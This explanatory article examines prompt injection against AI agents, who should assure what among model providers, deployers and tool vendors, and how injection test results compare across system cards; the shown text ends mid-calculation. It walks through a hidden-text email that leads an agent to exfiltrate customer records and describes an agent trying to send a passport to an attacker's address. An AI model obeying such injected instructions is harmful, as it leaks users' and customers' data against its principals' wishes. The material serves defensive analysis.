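# Who Should Assure What Against Prompt Injection: Model Providers, Agent Deployers and Tool Vendors

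## What is prompt injection, and who controls each part of an AI agent?

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type this text straight into the system, but most of the danger to agents comes from indirect prompt injection, where the instructions are in an email, web page or document that the system reads while working. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with an older attack on databases. Early the next year, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) described the indirect kind and showed it working against real products, including Bing's GPT-4 chat.

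Injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into producing something its maker forbids. Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two ignore injection because they see an embarrassing answer as the model vendor's problem. Injection became harder to ignore once companies connected models to tools, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction may forward the contents of a mailbox, where a chatbot would give a bad answer. The harm depends on the model, the agent's permissions, and the tools and content it uses. Different companies often control these, so it is not obvious who should vouch for the agent's safety, or on what evidence.

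### How an agent works

The term "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body founded by large model developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. At its centre is a large language model, a program that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. On its own, the model can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the text the model receives and carries out the requests in its output by calling tools, such as a database lookup or a mail server. Permissions determine what each tool can reach.

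Suppose a firm builds a sales assistant on a model it buys through an API, which lets its software send text to the model provider and get a reply. A connector from a third company links the assistant to the customer database. The assistant can send email, and it reads email from strangers because they are the source of new business. When an enquiry arrives, the harness combines the firm's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the email into one long text and sends it to the provider. The reply may contain a request to look up the sender's company. The harness then runs the lookup through the connector with the firm's credential, appends the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no further request.

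The firm's instructions, the stranger's email and the database rows all reach the model as one sequence. Labels mark where each part came from, and providers train models to rank some labels above others, but this does not guarantee that a model will follow the ranking. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent the source of a text and found that the way the text is written matters more than its label. A model can therefore give a line on a web page the authority of a user's request if it is phrased like one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes delimiters and written warnings as good practice that creates no "hard security boundary".

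### Why the database fix has no counterpart

The older attack is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the surname box may be able to read or alter the whole database. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the surname separately, so the database engine treats whatever arrives in the slot as a value, never as a command.

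In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, but a language model processes everything it receives in the same way, by predicting the next token. He gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve him for interview. Developers can try to detect such lines, train models to favour the real instructions, or mark the CV as data. These measures reduce the risk, but the model still has no inherent distinction between instructions and data.

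He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a model is "inherently confusable" and that anyone designing a system around one should plan for an attacker who can use every tool the model can call.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn a similar intuition into a theorem. They ask how well even an ideal observer could tell, from the numbers a model computes for a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

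P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of numbers lie: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98 the ideal observer would still be wrong once in a hundred cases. At the model's input the overlap is plain, because the word "send" has the same numerical form in the firm's instructions as in a stranger's email. For the later stages of the computation, where context has changed the numbers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it, though they cite successful published attacks in its support. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, and even if the argument holds it rules out only a guarantee. It sets no minimum for how often attacks succeed, and a provider might drive that rate very low.

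The theorem does not cover systems in which something outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead. David C reaches the same conclusion from practice, and advises designers to put fixed, non-AI checks around the model. Such checks can provide a narrow guarantee. For example, a rule that blocks mail to unknown addresses stops the agent from mailing the customer list to a stranger, but does not prevent a wrong price in a quotation. The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, also emphasises containment through sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), human oversight and tightly controlled access. Formal guidance is still to come.

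This difference matters for dividing responsibility. A SQL database engine enforces the separation between commands and data, and a website builder only has to use it. When an agent is bought in parts, one company makes the model, which can confuse instructions with data, and another writes the checks that can contain the effects of that confusion.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's rule of thumb is that injection can lead to data theft when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. An attacker who can reach such an agent can tell it to fetch the data and send it out. The sales assistant's mailbox alone gives it all three properties, because the inbox holds both private correspondence and strangers' messages, and the assistant can send mail. The connector exposes the customer database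 to an attacker as well.

The connector's vendor may not know which other tools the firm combines with its product, and cannot control that choice. Willison sees the same problem with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. In his experience, vendors have usually been quick to fix the leaks that researchers found in their own products, but they cannot protect customers who combine tools themselves.

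Removing any one of the three properties would stop this theft but would not make the assistant safe in general. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, calls the trifecta a helpful heuristic and adds that researchers have already seen attacks work with only two of the properties. An assistant that cannot send anything could still follow instructions in a stranger's email to delete or falsify customer records.

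### Who can see and change what

The table sets out the usual position when a firm buys its model through an API and its connector from a third company.

| Party | Can change | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider: trains the model and supplies it | The model's training; safeguards around it, such as classifiers that flag injections | The text the firm sends and the model's replies, as far as its data terms allow | How far the firm's credentials reach; what a tool does with a request |
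| Deployer: assembles or configures the agent and puts it to use | Instructions, choice of tools, permissions, approval steps, logging | The assistant's whole run on the firm's own systems | The model's training; the code of a connector that its vendor hosts |
| Tool vendor: supplies the connector | The connector's functions, description, limits and results | Each request and the credential that comes with it | The email that led to the request; the firm's other tools |
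| End user: the salesperson | The task; approvals; sometimes which accounts to connect | Whatever the assistant displays | Hidden text; tool requests that never appear on screen |
| Another organisation whose agent writes to the assistant | Its own agent's messages | The assistant's replies | Everything inside the firm |

One company can fill several of these roles, as when a model provider sells a finished browser agent. Companies can also split a role, as when a consultancy builds the assistant and the firm operates it. Documents also differ in whom they call "developers". The Frontier Model Forum describes them as responsible for the underlying models. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies, uses the term for the people who design the agent. A duty assigned to "the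 developer" may therefore apply to different companies in different documents.

Deployers may be unable to inspect much of what their agents rely on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study by the security vendor Ox Security, which found that 67% of MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to tools, ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, where customers could not independently verify the code. The study tracked suspicious components, so the share may differ among ordinary connectors, but no firm that uses a hosted connector can independently verify its code.

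### One hidden instruction, step by step

Suppose a stranger emails the firm to ask for a quotation. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the stranger has added that preparing the quotation requires looking up the firm's fifty largest customers and sending their contact details and prices to a given address.

1. **The email arrives.** The harness copies its full text, white letters included, into the prompt. The deployer could have stripped out invisible text or kept mail from unknown senders away from an assistant with database access. A filter for suspicious phrases would have been weaker protection, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

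2. **The text reaches the model provider.** A classifier there could have flagged the hidden lines. The model's training could also have led it to treat them as part of the letter and simply draft a quotation. Either defence works some of the time, and how often is something the provider can measure.

3. **The model's reply contains a request for fifty customer records.** The deployer's harness could have refused it, since answering a stranger's enquiry requires nobody else's records. David C passes on a simple rule for such cases: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party.

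4. **The connector receives the request.** The credential is valid and the query is well formed. The tool vendor could have built the connector to return one customer at a time, or to require a separate permission for bulk exports. It could not have recognised the theft as such, because it never saw the email.

5. **The model's next reply contains an email to the attacker's address, with the records in it.** The deployer could have allowed outgoing mail only to approved recipients, one of the limits that the Frontier Model Forum suggests for a very similar attack.

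6. **The salesperson sees a prompt to approve a message to a new lead.** If it displays the recipient and the full text, he or she could refuse. People who approve dozens of such messages a day may click through, and if the firm has switched approvals off, the end user has no chance at all.

### Sound parts, unsafe whole

Engineers who have to show that a system is safe often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument supports claims specific enough to be true or false, such as "No text in an incoming email can cause the assistant to send customer records outside the firm." "The assistant is secure" is too vague to test. Evidence is anything that gives a reason to believe a claim, such as the results of attack tests, a record of the assistant's permissions or a review of the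 connector's code. The setting is essential because a test of the model with no tools attached is weak evidence about the same model with access to a mailbox and a customer database.

After the customer list is stolen, each party can make a true claim about its own part. The model provider can say that its model resisted most injections in its published tests and that it told customers to add their own controls. The connector's vendor can say that the connector answered an authorised request as documented. The firm can say that it configured each tool according to the vendor's instructions, and the salesperson can say that nothing on the screen looked wrong. The claim about incoming email was false throughout, but none of the four had made it.

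The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that risks in agents often emerge from interactions between components, so analysing the components separately is not enough. In one of their scenarios, a company adds a third-party scheduling component to a customer-support agent without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions it stored at start-up, and poor separation between agents lets the attacker reach those that handle billing and refunds. The damage results from these weaknesses combined, some of which are on the customer's side and some on the vendor's.

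The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility. That view suits a body of model developers, but the table gives it some support. The deployer cannot change the model's training or inspect a hosted connector, so part of any argument it makes about security has to rest on what other companies tell it. There is still a case for holding the deployer alone responsible. In the sales example, it could have intervened at three of the six steps, and only it knew that the assistant combined private data, strangers' email and outgoing mail. The records would not do much to settle the question afterwards, because the provider's log would contain a request and a reply, the connector's log a valid query, and the mail server's log an ordinary message to a prospective customer.

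## How can separate safety arguments be joined into one?

After the theft of the customer list, four parties could each defend a claim about their own part of the sales assistant, but nobody had made a claim about the whole assistant. Aircraft builders, car makers and auditors faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because they also depend on parts whose makers do not know what the finished system will look like. In all their solutions, the supplier writes down what it assumes about the rest of the system, which engineers call an interface assumption, and someone has to make sure the assumption is true. The solutions differ mainly in who is responsible for that.

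### Safety cases in modules

By 2001 aircraft designers were moving towards shared computers that could run many functions in different arrangements. A safety case written for one fixed arrangement would need reworking after every change. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed dividing the safety case into parts that match the parts of the system, so that the argument for a new piece of hardware or software could be added along with it.

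Kelly used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents a safety case as a diagram. The main claim, or goal, is at the top. Smaller goals support it, and the smallest rest on evidence such as test results. Notes beside the goals record their context, the conditions under which the goals hold.

In a modular case, some of each module's goals are public so that other modules can cite them. A goal cited from another module is called an away goal because its supporting argument is elsewhere. The firm with the sales assistant might start its module with the missing claim as the top goal, which is that no incoming email can make the assistant leak customer records. Below that, it could cite the away goal "The connector returns one customer's record per request", which the connector's vendor supports in its own module.

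Under the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), anyone who cites an away goal asserts that the other party's context is consistent with their own. A firm that cites a vendor's claim is therefore responsible for ensuring that its own deployment meets the vendor's stated assumptions. If the claim holds only for credentials without bulk-export rights and the firm has issued a credential with those rights, the error is in the firm's argument.

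This works only if the firm can see the assumption. Kelly wants every piece of context to be visible at the module's interface, however deep in the argument it lies, and cites the Ariane V rocket as an example of how severe the effects can be when reused components carry undeclared assumptions.

A group of British aerospace companies later tried the method on an aircraft system. Kelly had suggested that the parties record each agreement between modules, which he called a contract, in a table of matched goals, shared context and evidence. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* that the companies found the tables hard to use, partly because they had no room for the reasoning that leads from one party's goal to the other's. The companies made the contract a small argument module instead.

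That reasoning has to account for limits like the one in their simplified example, where one module claims that the computer keeps applications apart, but a note lower down limits the evidence to two partitions, p and q. If the contract omits that limit, an application in another partition will rely on a guarantee that doesn't cover it. A model provider's headline figure for resisting injection could mislead a deployer in the same way if it left out the test conditions.

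Fenn and colleagues add that only a module's owner should be able to make its goals public. A provider that publishes a reassuring result in a research paper has not necessarily offered it as support for a deployer's safety case.

Recent work has applied these methods to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) sets out a GSN argument that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Its example hazards are deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes building a full safety case as a network of reusable modules, in which only the specific claims and evidence change between systems.

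Reused modules still have to be joined, which is the hardest step. Kelly first matches the goals one module needs with those the other supports. He then checks that their context and evidence agree, and finally that every cross-reference points to something that exists. He describes the check for agreement as easy to state and hard to satisfy. For instance, one module's evidence may be based on two parts being independent, while another module's description of the system shows a connection between them.

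Even well-matched modules do not make a complete argument. Kelly says that the case must also include modules that examine how the parts interact. In the sales assistant, for example, the vendor's claim would remain true if the connector kept to one record per request while the harness collected fifty records in fifty requests. Only the firm knows enough about the combination to write the missing module.

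### Guarantees with conditions

Kelly compares his module interfaces to an older technique for specifying software, now usually called assume-guarantee reasoning. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies it to the sequence of tool calls that an agent makes. A contract consists of an assumption A about the component's surroundings and a guarantee G about the component itself. If B is the set of all behaviours the component can produce, it fulfils the contract when

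B ⊆ G ∪ Ā

where Ā contains the behaviours in which the assumption fails. In the paper's example, the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

Under the formula, the component has no obligations once A fails. An agent that receives false authorisation data could refund any amount and still fulfil its contract. For the same reason, all four claims can be true even when a customer list has been stolen. Somebody has to establish A separately, either by checking it or by getting another party to guarantee it.

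For the sales assistant, the contracts might look like this, with invented figures:

| Party | If ... | then ... |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | the firm uses the tested model version, keeps the provider's injection classifier on, and passes emails in the field meant for untrusted content | the model obeys at most 2% of hostile instructions like those in the provider's tests |
| Tool vendor | the firm gives the assistant a credential without bulk-export rights | the connector returns at most one customer's record per request |
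| Deployer (the firm) | the provider and the vendor keep their guarantees, and about ten hostile emails arrive in a year | the firm's permissions let at most half of the obeyed instructions do harm, so injected emails cause at most 0.1 harmful events a year on average |
| End user (the salesperson) | the approval screen shows the real recipient and the full message, and requests are few enough to read | the salesperson rejects any message that would send customer data to a stranger |
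| Another organisation whose agent writes to the assistant | the firm verifies the digital signature on each message | the message came from that organisation's agent |

The salesperson's line is more an instruction than a guarantee, since people miss things even on a clear screen. The other organisation's guarantee does not cover injection, because its agent may have picked up a hostile instruction elsewhere and passed it on in a correctly signed message.

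Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the provider considers a 2% injection success rate acceptable because customers have approval screens, while the firm switches approvals off because the model resists 98% of injections. Each party's reason depends on the other party's precaution. The GSN standard allows two modules to support each other as long as the combined argument does not become circular, and detecting circularity requires someone who can read both modules.

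Contracts also need supporting evidence. Šljivo and Gallina attach evidence to each assumption-guarantee pair, then use these pairs to generate parts of the safety argument when engineers reuse a component. They tried this on a component that its makers developed in isolation and then reused in a wheel loader, a type of construction vehicle.

### Who checks the assumption?

Makers of car components often do not know how a vehicle will use their part or what other parts it must work with. Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* describes how ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, addresses this with the "safety element out of context". The supplier develops the part for an assumed vehicle and lists the assumptions. Many component makers were highly critical of this approach at first, but most have since adapted.

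The customer then has to check the list. The chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* makes the system integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling every "assumption of use". According to the certification company Intertek (2026), such a part also comes with assumptions about its environment, including interfaces and communication protocols, and with a safety manual that explains how to integrate, configure and test it.

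A general-purpose model resembles such a part, because the provider trains it without a particular customer's agent in mind. But a model's customer has a harder check to make. A car maker can measure whether a chip's supply voltage stays within the stated limits. The firm can check whether it has switched the classifier on, but it cannot easily tell whether future hostile emails will resemble the attacks in the provider's tests.

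Car makers and suppliers that develop a part together can divide the safety work in a Development Interface Agreement, the subject of a paper by Frese, Hatebur and colleagues (2018). A large company that commissions an agent could negotiate a similar agreement with the builder, but a small firm that buys model access on standard terms probably could not. The car industry found dividing the work difficult even with the help of a standard, ISO 26262. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) lists this division among the challenges of applying the standard and describes problems with the out-of-context approach in a typical supply chain.

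The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, assign the check to an outside evaluator. EURO MILS, a European research project, explains that evaluating a whole system at once becomes too costly as its complexity grows. Evaluators can instead assess the components separately and combine the results with as little extra work as possible. In one version, called the composed assurance package, the maker of a dependent component, such as an application, describes what it needs from a base component, such as an operating system. An evaluator then analyses how the two interact.

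An independent check of this kind would suit a model and a connector from different companies, but it is slow. A Common Criteria certificate applies only to the version the evaluator examined, and AI companies can change a model or a tool description much faster than a laboratory can repeat an evaluation.

SOC 2 reports, which many software buyers will know, use a looser arrangement. In these reports, an auditor gives an opinion on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The reports also list "complementary user entity controls", the precautions the service company expects its customers to take. The service company writes this list in consultation with its auditors. Wolf & Company's *Understanding Complementary User Entity Controls* notes that contracts do not always spell out these expectations. Scytale, a compliance company, says customers must carry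 out the controls and their own auditors or internal audit staff should check them.

Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors, describes how that check can be missed. A vendor's SOC 2 report arrives with a clean opinion, and the customer's audit team marks its review as done. Months later, an inspector asks who confirmed that the customer had removed former employees' access. The report had assumed that the customer would do this, and nobody had tested whether it did. Crowe's *What Are CUECs in SOC Reports and Why Do They Matter?* warns that unclear lists can also lead to disputes over who was responsible.

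A model provider could add "keep the injection classifier on" to such a list without changing the format of its report. The auditor would still give the provider a clean opinion even if every customer ignored that instruction.

### Multiplying the parts

Suppose the firm wants to estimate how often an injected email will do harm. It assumes that strangers send 10,000 messages a year and that 1 in 1,000 is hostile. It takes the 2% from the provider's contract and estimates that its own permissions let half of the obeyed instructions do harm. All these figures are assumptions for the sake of illustration. The expected number of harmful events in a year is

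10,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.1

or one every ten years on average.

Now suppose the firm never switched on the classifier on which the 2% depended, and that without it the model obeys 30% of hostile instructions. The result becomes

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 1.5

or three harmful events every two years. If exactly ten hostile emails arrive in a year and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of at least one harmful event rises from about 10% to 80%. The provider has still fulfilled its contract, because the condition attached to its guarantee failed. Unless somebody checks the setting, the firm's safety case will continue to give the risk as 0.1.

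### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, work out how probabilities of this kind combine. They propose three successive layers of checks for AI agents. One checks the plan against the user's intent and the rules, another whether the situation is one in which the agent may act, and the last how the action unfolds. Each layer's guarantee provides the next layer's assumption. The probability that all three hold is

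P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

This rule of probability always holds, but using it is harder because it requires each layer's success rate given what happened in the layers before it. A supplier that tests its part in isolation does not measure that conditional rate.

Bensalem and colleagues also use a bound that does not assume independence. If the three layers hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three hold is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. For three layers at 0.99, the bound is 0.97, almost the same as the product. At 0.6 each, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, so the method helps only when every layer is already very reliable.

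In the sales assistant, an injection does harm only if the model obeys it and the permissions allow the action, so dependence between those two factors has a limited effect. An attacker who learns what the permissions allow will ask only for those things. Every obeyed instruction may then do harm, which raises the estimate from 0.1 to 0.2.

The 2% can go wrong by much more. It might mean that any hostile email has a one-in-fifty chance of success. Someone who sends fifty emails would then have a 64% chance that the model obeys at least one. The same 2% might instead mean that one wording in fifty works every time. An attacker who finds that wording can keep using it, and if all ten hostile emails in a year contain it, the firm should expect

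10 × 1 × 0.5 = 5

harmful events, fifty times the original estimate. The attacker also decides how many emails to send, so the assumed 1 in 1,000 may not last once attacks on the firm begin to pay.

Adding another defence can create false confidence if it shares a weakness with the existing one. Suppose the firm has a second copy of the same model review outgoing mail and assumes that this copy also misses only 2% of attacks. Multiplying by 2% reduces the estimate from 0.1 harmful events a year to 0.002, but this relies on the hidden assumption Kelly warns about, that the two copies fail independently. If the attacks that deceive the first copy also deceive the second, the real figure stays close to 0.1.

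The firm's assistant also has different instructions and tools from those the provider used to measure the 2% rate, so the rate may not apply to it. Bensalem and colleagues list two related problems as unsolved: how to estimate such probabilities from runs that are neither independent nor alike, and how to adjust a contract gradually as conditions drift from the test conditions.

Finally, parts change after everyone has signed off. Kelly wanted contracts to limit the effects of change, so that a supplier could rework the inside of a component without affecting other modules, as long as it still met its guarantee. But a provider that retrains a model has to repeat the tests to know whether the 2% still holds. The connector's vendor may regard a clearer tool description as a documentation fix, but the model reads that description, so the conditions are no longer the same as in earlier tests.

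### Guarantees that do not depend on the model

Some of these difficulties disappear if the claim does not depend on the model's behaviour. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which the parties write conditions in a formal language and an agent must prove, before each tool call, that the call will meet them. The agent can reach the outside world only through a program called the Airlock, which checks the proof and carries out the call only if the proof is correct.

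In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip and obtain a visa. The Airlock holds a passport that the agent may send only to the consulate. The agent then receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and it tries to do so. The agent cannot prove that the recipient is approved, so the passport stays in the Airlock. The model has failed completely without causing the harm the family feared. If the sales firm could enforce "customer records go only to approved addresses" in the same way, the 2% would no longer matter for that theft.

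The remaining assumptions concern parts that are easier to inspect. Ciliberto and colleagues say that the parties must trust a small proof checker, the Airlock's open software and the descriptions of what the tools do, and they assign each assumption to whoever is responsible for it. The vendor would probably be responsible for the connector's description. If the vendor describes the connector as returning one record but it returns fifty, even a valid proof won't protect anyone.

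The approach also needs conditions that someone can state precisely. The travel contract relies on a model with a fixed prompt to judge from photos and reviews whether a hotel is good enough, and it treats the model's verdict as true. Strangers write the reviews, so an attacker might be able to inject instructions there. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot repair an agreement whose terms are wrong. Their proofs, formalised in the proof-checking language Lean, cover one agent under one contract.

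### What an interface document must contain

Deployers will continue to need some evidence about the model, since fixed checks cannot rule out every harm. The older methods and the failures of the multiplication together suggest what a supplier should give its customer in writing. A document from the model provider to the sales firm could contain the following, again with invented entries:

| Item | Example entry |
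|---|---|
| Claim | The model obeys at most 2% of hostile instructions in emails, counted per attempt |
| Test conditions | The attacks used, the number of attempts at each, whether the testers adapted them to the model's responses, and the instructions, tools and safeguards in place |
| Version | The exact model and classifier, with the text of the tool descriptions used in the tests |
| Assumptions of use | Classifier on; emails passed in the field for untrusted content; a named person at the firm confirms both every month |
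| Expiry | Six months after the tests, or earlier if the provider withdraws the claim |
| Notice of change | Thirty days before a change to the model or classifier; immediately if the provider learns of an attack that defeats the claim |
| What voids the claim | Classifier off; a new tool; an edited tool description; emails in a language that the tests did not cover |

The claim has to state its unit, because 2% of attempts and 2% of test scenarios are different risks when an attacker can try repeatedly. It also needs an expiry date, even if no version changes, because attackers continue to learn.

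Much of the table also applies to the connector's vendor. The vendor's version entry should cover the tool description, and the vendor should give notice before editing that description. The firm also needs to tell the provider when it adds a tool. Otherwise the provider cannot know about the tool or warn the firm that the claim no longer applies.

The firm should be able to detect any condition that voids the claim while the assistant is running. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes a way to track whether an assumption has failed or the agent has violated its guarantee. The firm's harness could do something simpler, such as recording the classifier's status at every call and blocking outgoing mail whenever the classifier is off.

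Some changes will arrive without thirty days' notice, for example when a provider has to fix a serious flaw quickly. Until someone repeats the tests on the new version, the firm should use the 30% it assumed for an unprotected model and decide whether to run the assistant at 1.5 harmful events a year.

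## What can a model provider honestly claim?

The 2% in the sales firm's contract was invented, but real providers publish their figures in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. A card can contain very different figures for the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, includes two browser tests of another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. Mythos 5 followed injected instructions in 29.7% of attempts in one test and in none in the other, because Anthropic had switched on its own product's safeguards in the second test. A customer who builds an agent on the model needs to know which figure applies to that agent.

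### Results by type of work

Anthropic tests its models at coding, browsing and computer use, in which the model operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking. The testers hide an attacker's instructions in what the model reads and run each scenario many times. They then calculate the attempt rate, which is the share of all attack attempts that succeed, and the scenario rate, which is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

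Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and the card for Opus 5 in July. The table shows both models' figures with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Test | Model | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
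| | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, safeguards of May | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.5% | 5 of 129 |
| | Opus 4.8, safeguards of July | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| | Opus 5, safeguards of July | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

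In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards are probes, small detectors that flag tool results resembling injected instructions. In the July browser test, Anthropic used auto mode, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

VentureBeat reported the browser attack success rate for Opus 4.8 as 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Both figures match the card, but they are percentages of individual attempts. Attackers succeeded at least once in 63% of the environments without safeguards and in 4% with them.

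Safeguards that work well for one type of task may do little for another. For Opus 4.8, they cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded by a factor of about 60 in browser use but by less than a third in computer use, where the number of vulnerable scenarios rose from seven to eight. Anthropic attributes the rise to a single successful attempt in a scenario that had previously withstood all 200.

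Newer models are not always more resistant. In coding with safeguards on, 2.09% of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.43% against its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic considered this an acceptable tradeoff for fewer false alarms about harmless text. A provider therefore has to specify the exact model and type of work in its claim, since "Claude resists injection" could refer to any row of the table.

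### One model, six results

No standard exists for these measurements. VentureBeat compared four companies in spring 2026 and found that Google claimed increased resistance for Gemini 3 without giving a number, while Meta had tested a separate set of protective programs. Those programs reduced successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, but this is evidence about the programs, not about any particular model.

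The prompt injection section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave only one number, a score of 0.963, according to VentureBeat, for resisting known attacks through connectors. The model's predecessor had scored 0.998. The blogger thezvi objected in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI did not describe exactly what it was measuring, and that a realistic test could not produce a score as high as 99.8%.

Less than three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) listed a higher score for GPT-5.5 on the connector test, 1.000. OpenAI offers only the general explanation that its comparison values come from recent snapshots of older models and may vary slightly from those in earlier cards. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate fell from 3.7% to less than 0.05% under the same model name. A customer would need to know which snapshot it was using to know which figure applied.

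OpenAI has since published more results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models in that family. The table below also includes results from Gray Swan, a security company whose attack collection appears in both companies' cards, and from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Known attacks through connectors | less than 0.05% |
| Stronger attacks through search and function calls | 9.0% |
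| Indirect injections by GPT-Red, per attempt | 3.77% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, one attempt | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, up to 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, up to 15 attempts | 27.0% |

The choice of test even changes which model in the family looks safest. On Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks, Sol has the lowest attack success rate at 15 attempts, followed by Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%. The order is reversed against GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives rates of 2.94% for Luna, 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol. Terra does best in the search and function-calling test, so a firm that wanted the most resistant model could justify buying any of the three.

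### Comparing companies

The Gray Swan benchmark is meant to make comparisons between companies fairer by testing every model against the same attacks. Gray Swan built it with the British and American government institutes for AI security and several model developers. Contestants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios involving harms such as data theft or unwanted payments, and the benchmark's makers selected 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models.

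Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. The comparison may favour the competitors, because the Claude models ran without additional safeguards and the others ran on their public endpoints, which may include safeguards.

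The result still applies only to these attacks. Anthropic warns that the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because the contestants targeted that model. Attacks developed against one model tend to make it look worse than models the attackers did not target.

OpenAI's later model, Astra, has a better score, but on a different set of attacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, with safeguards on, on 1,810 Gray Swan attacks. Sol's rate on the same set was 27.0%, so these attacks were probably harder than those in Anthropic's comparison. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different attacks and safeguards, so they cannot establish which model is safer.

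### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker who can send one email can usually send more. If every attempt had the same chance of success p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For GPT-5.6 Sol, with p at 3.1% and k at 15, this gives 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%. The benchmark result is 20.0%.

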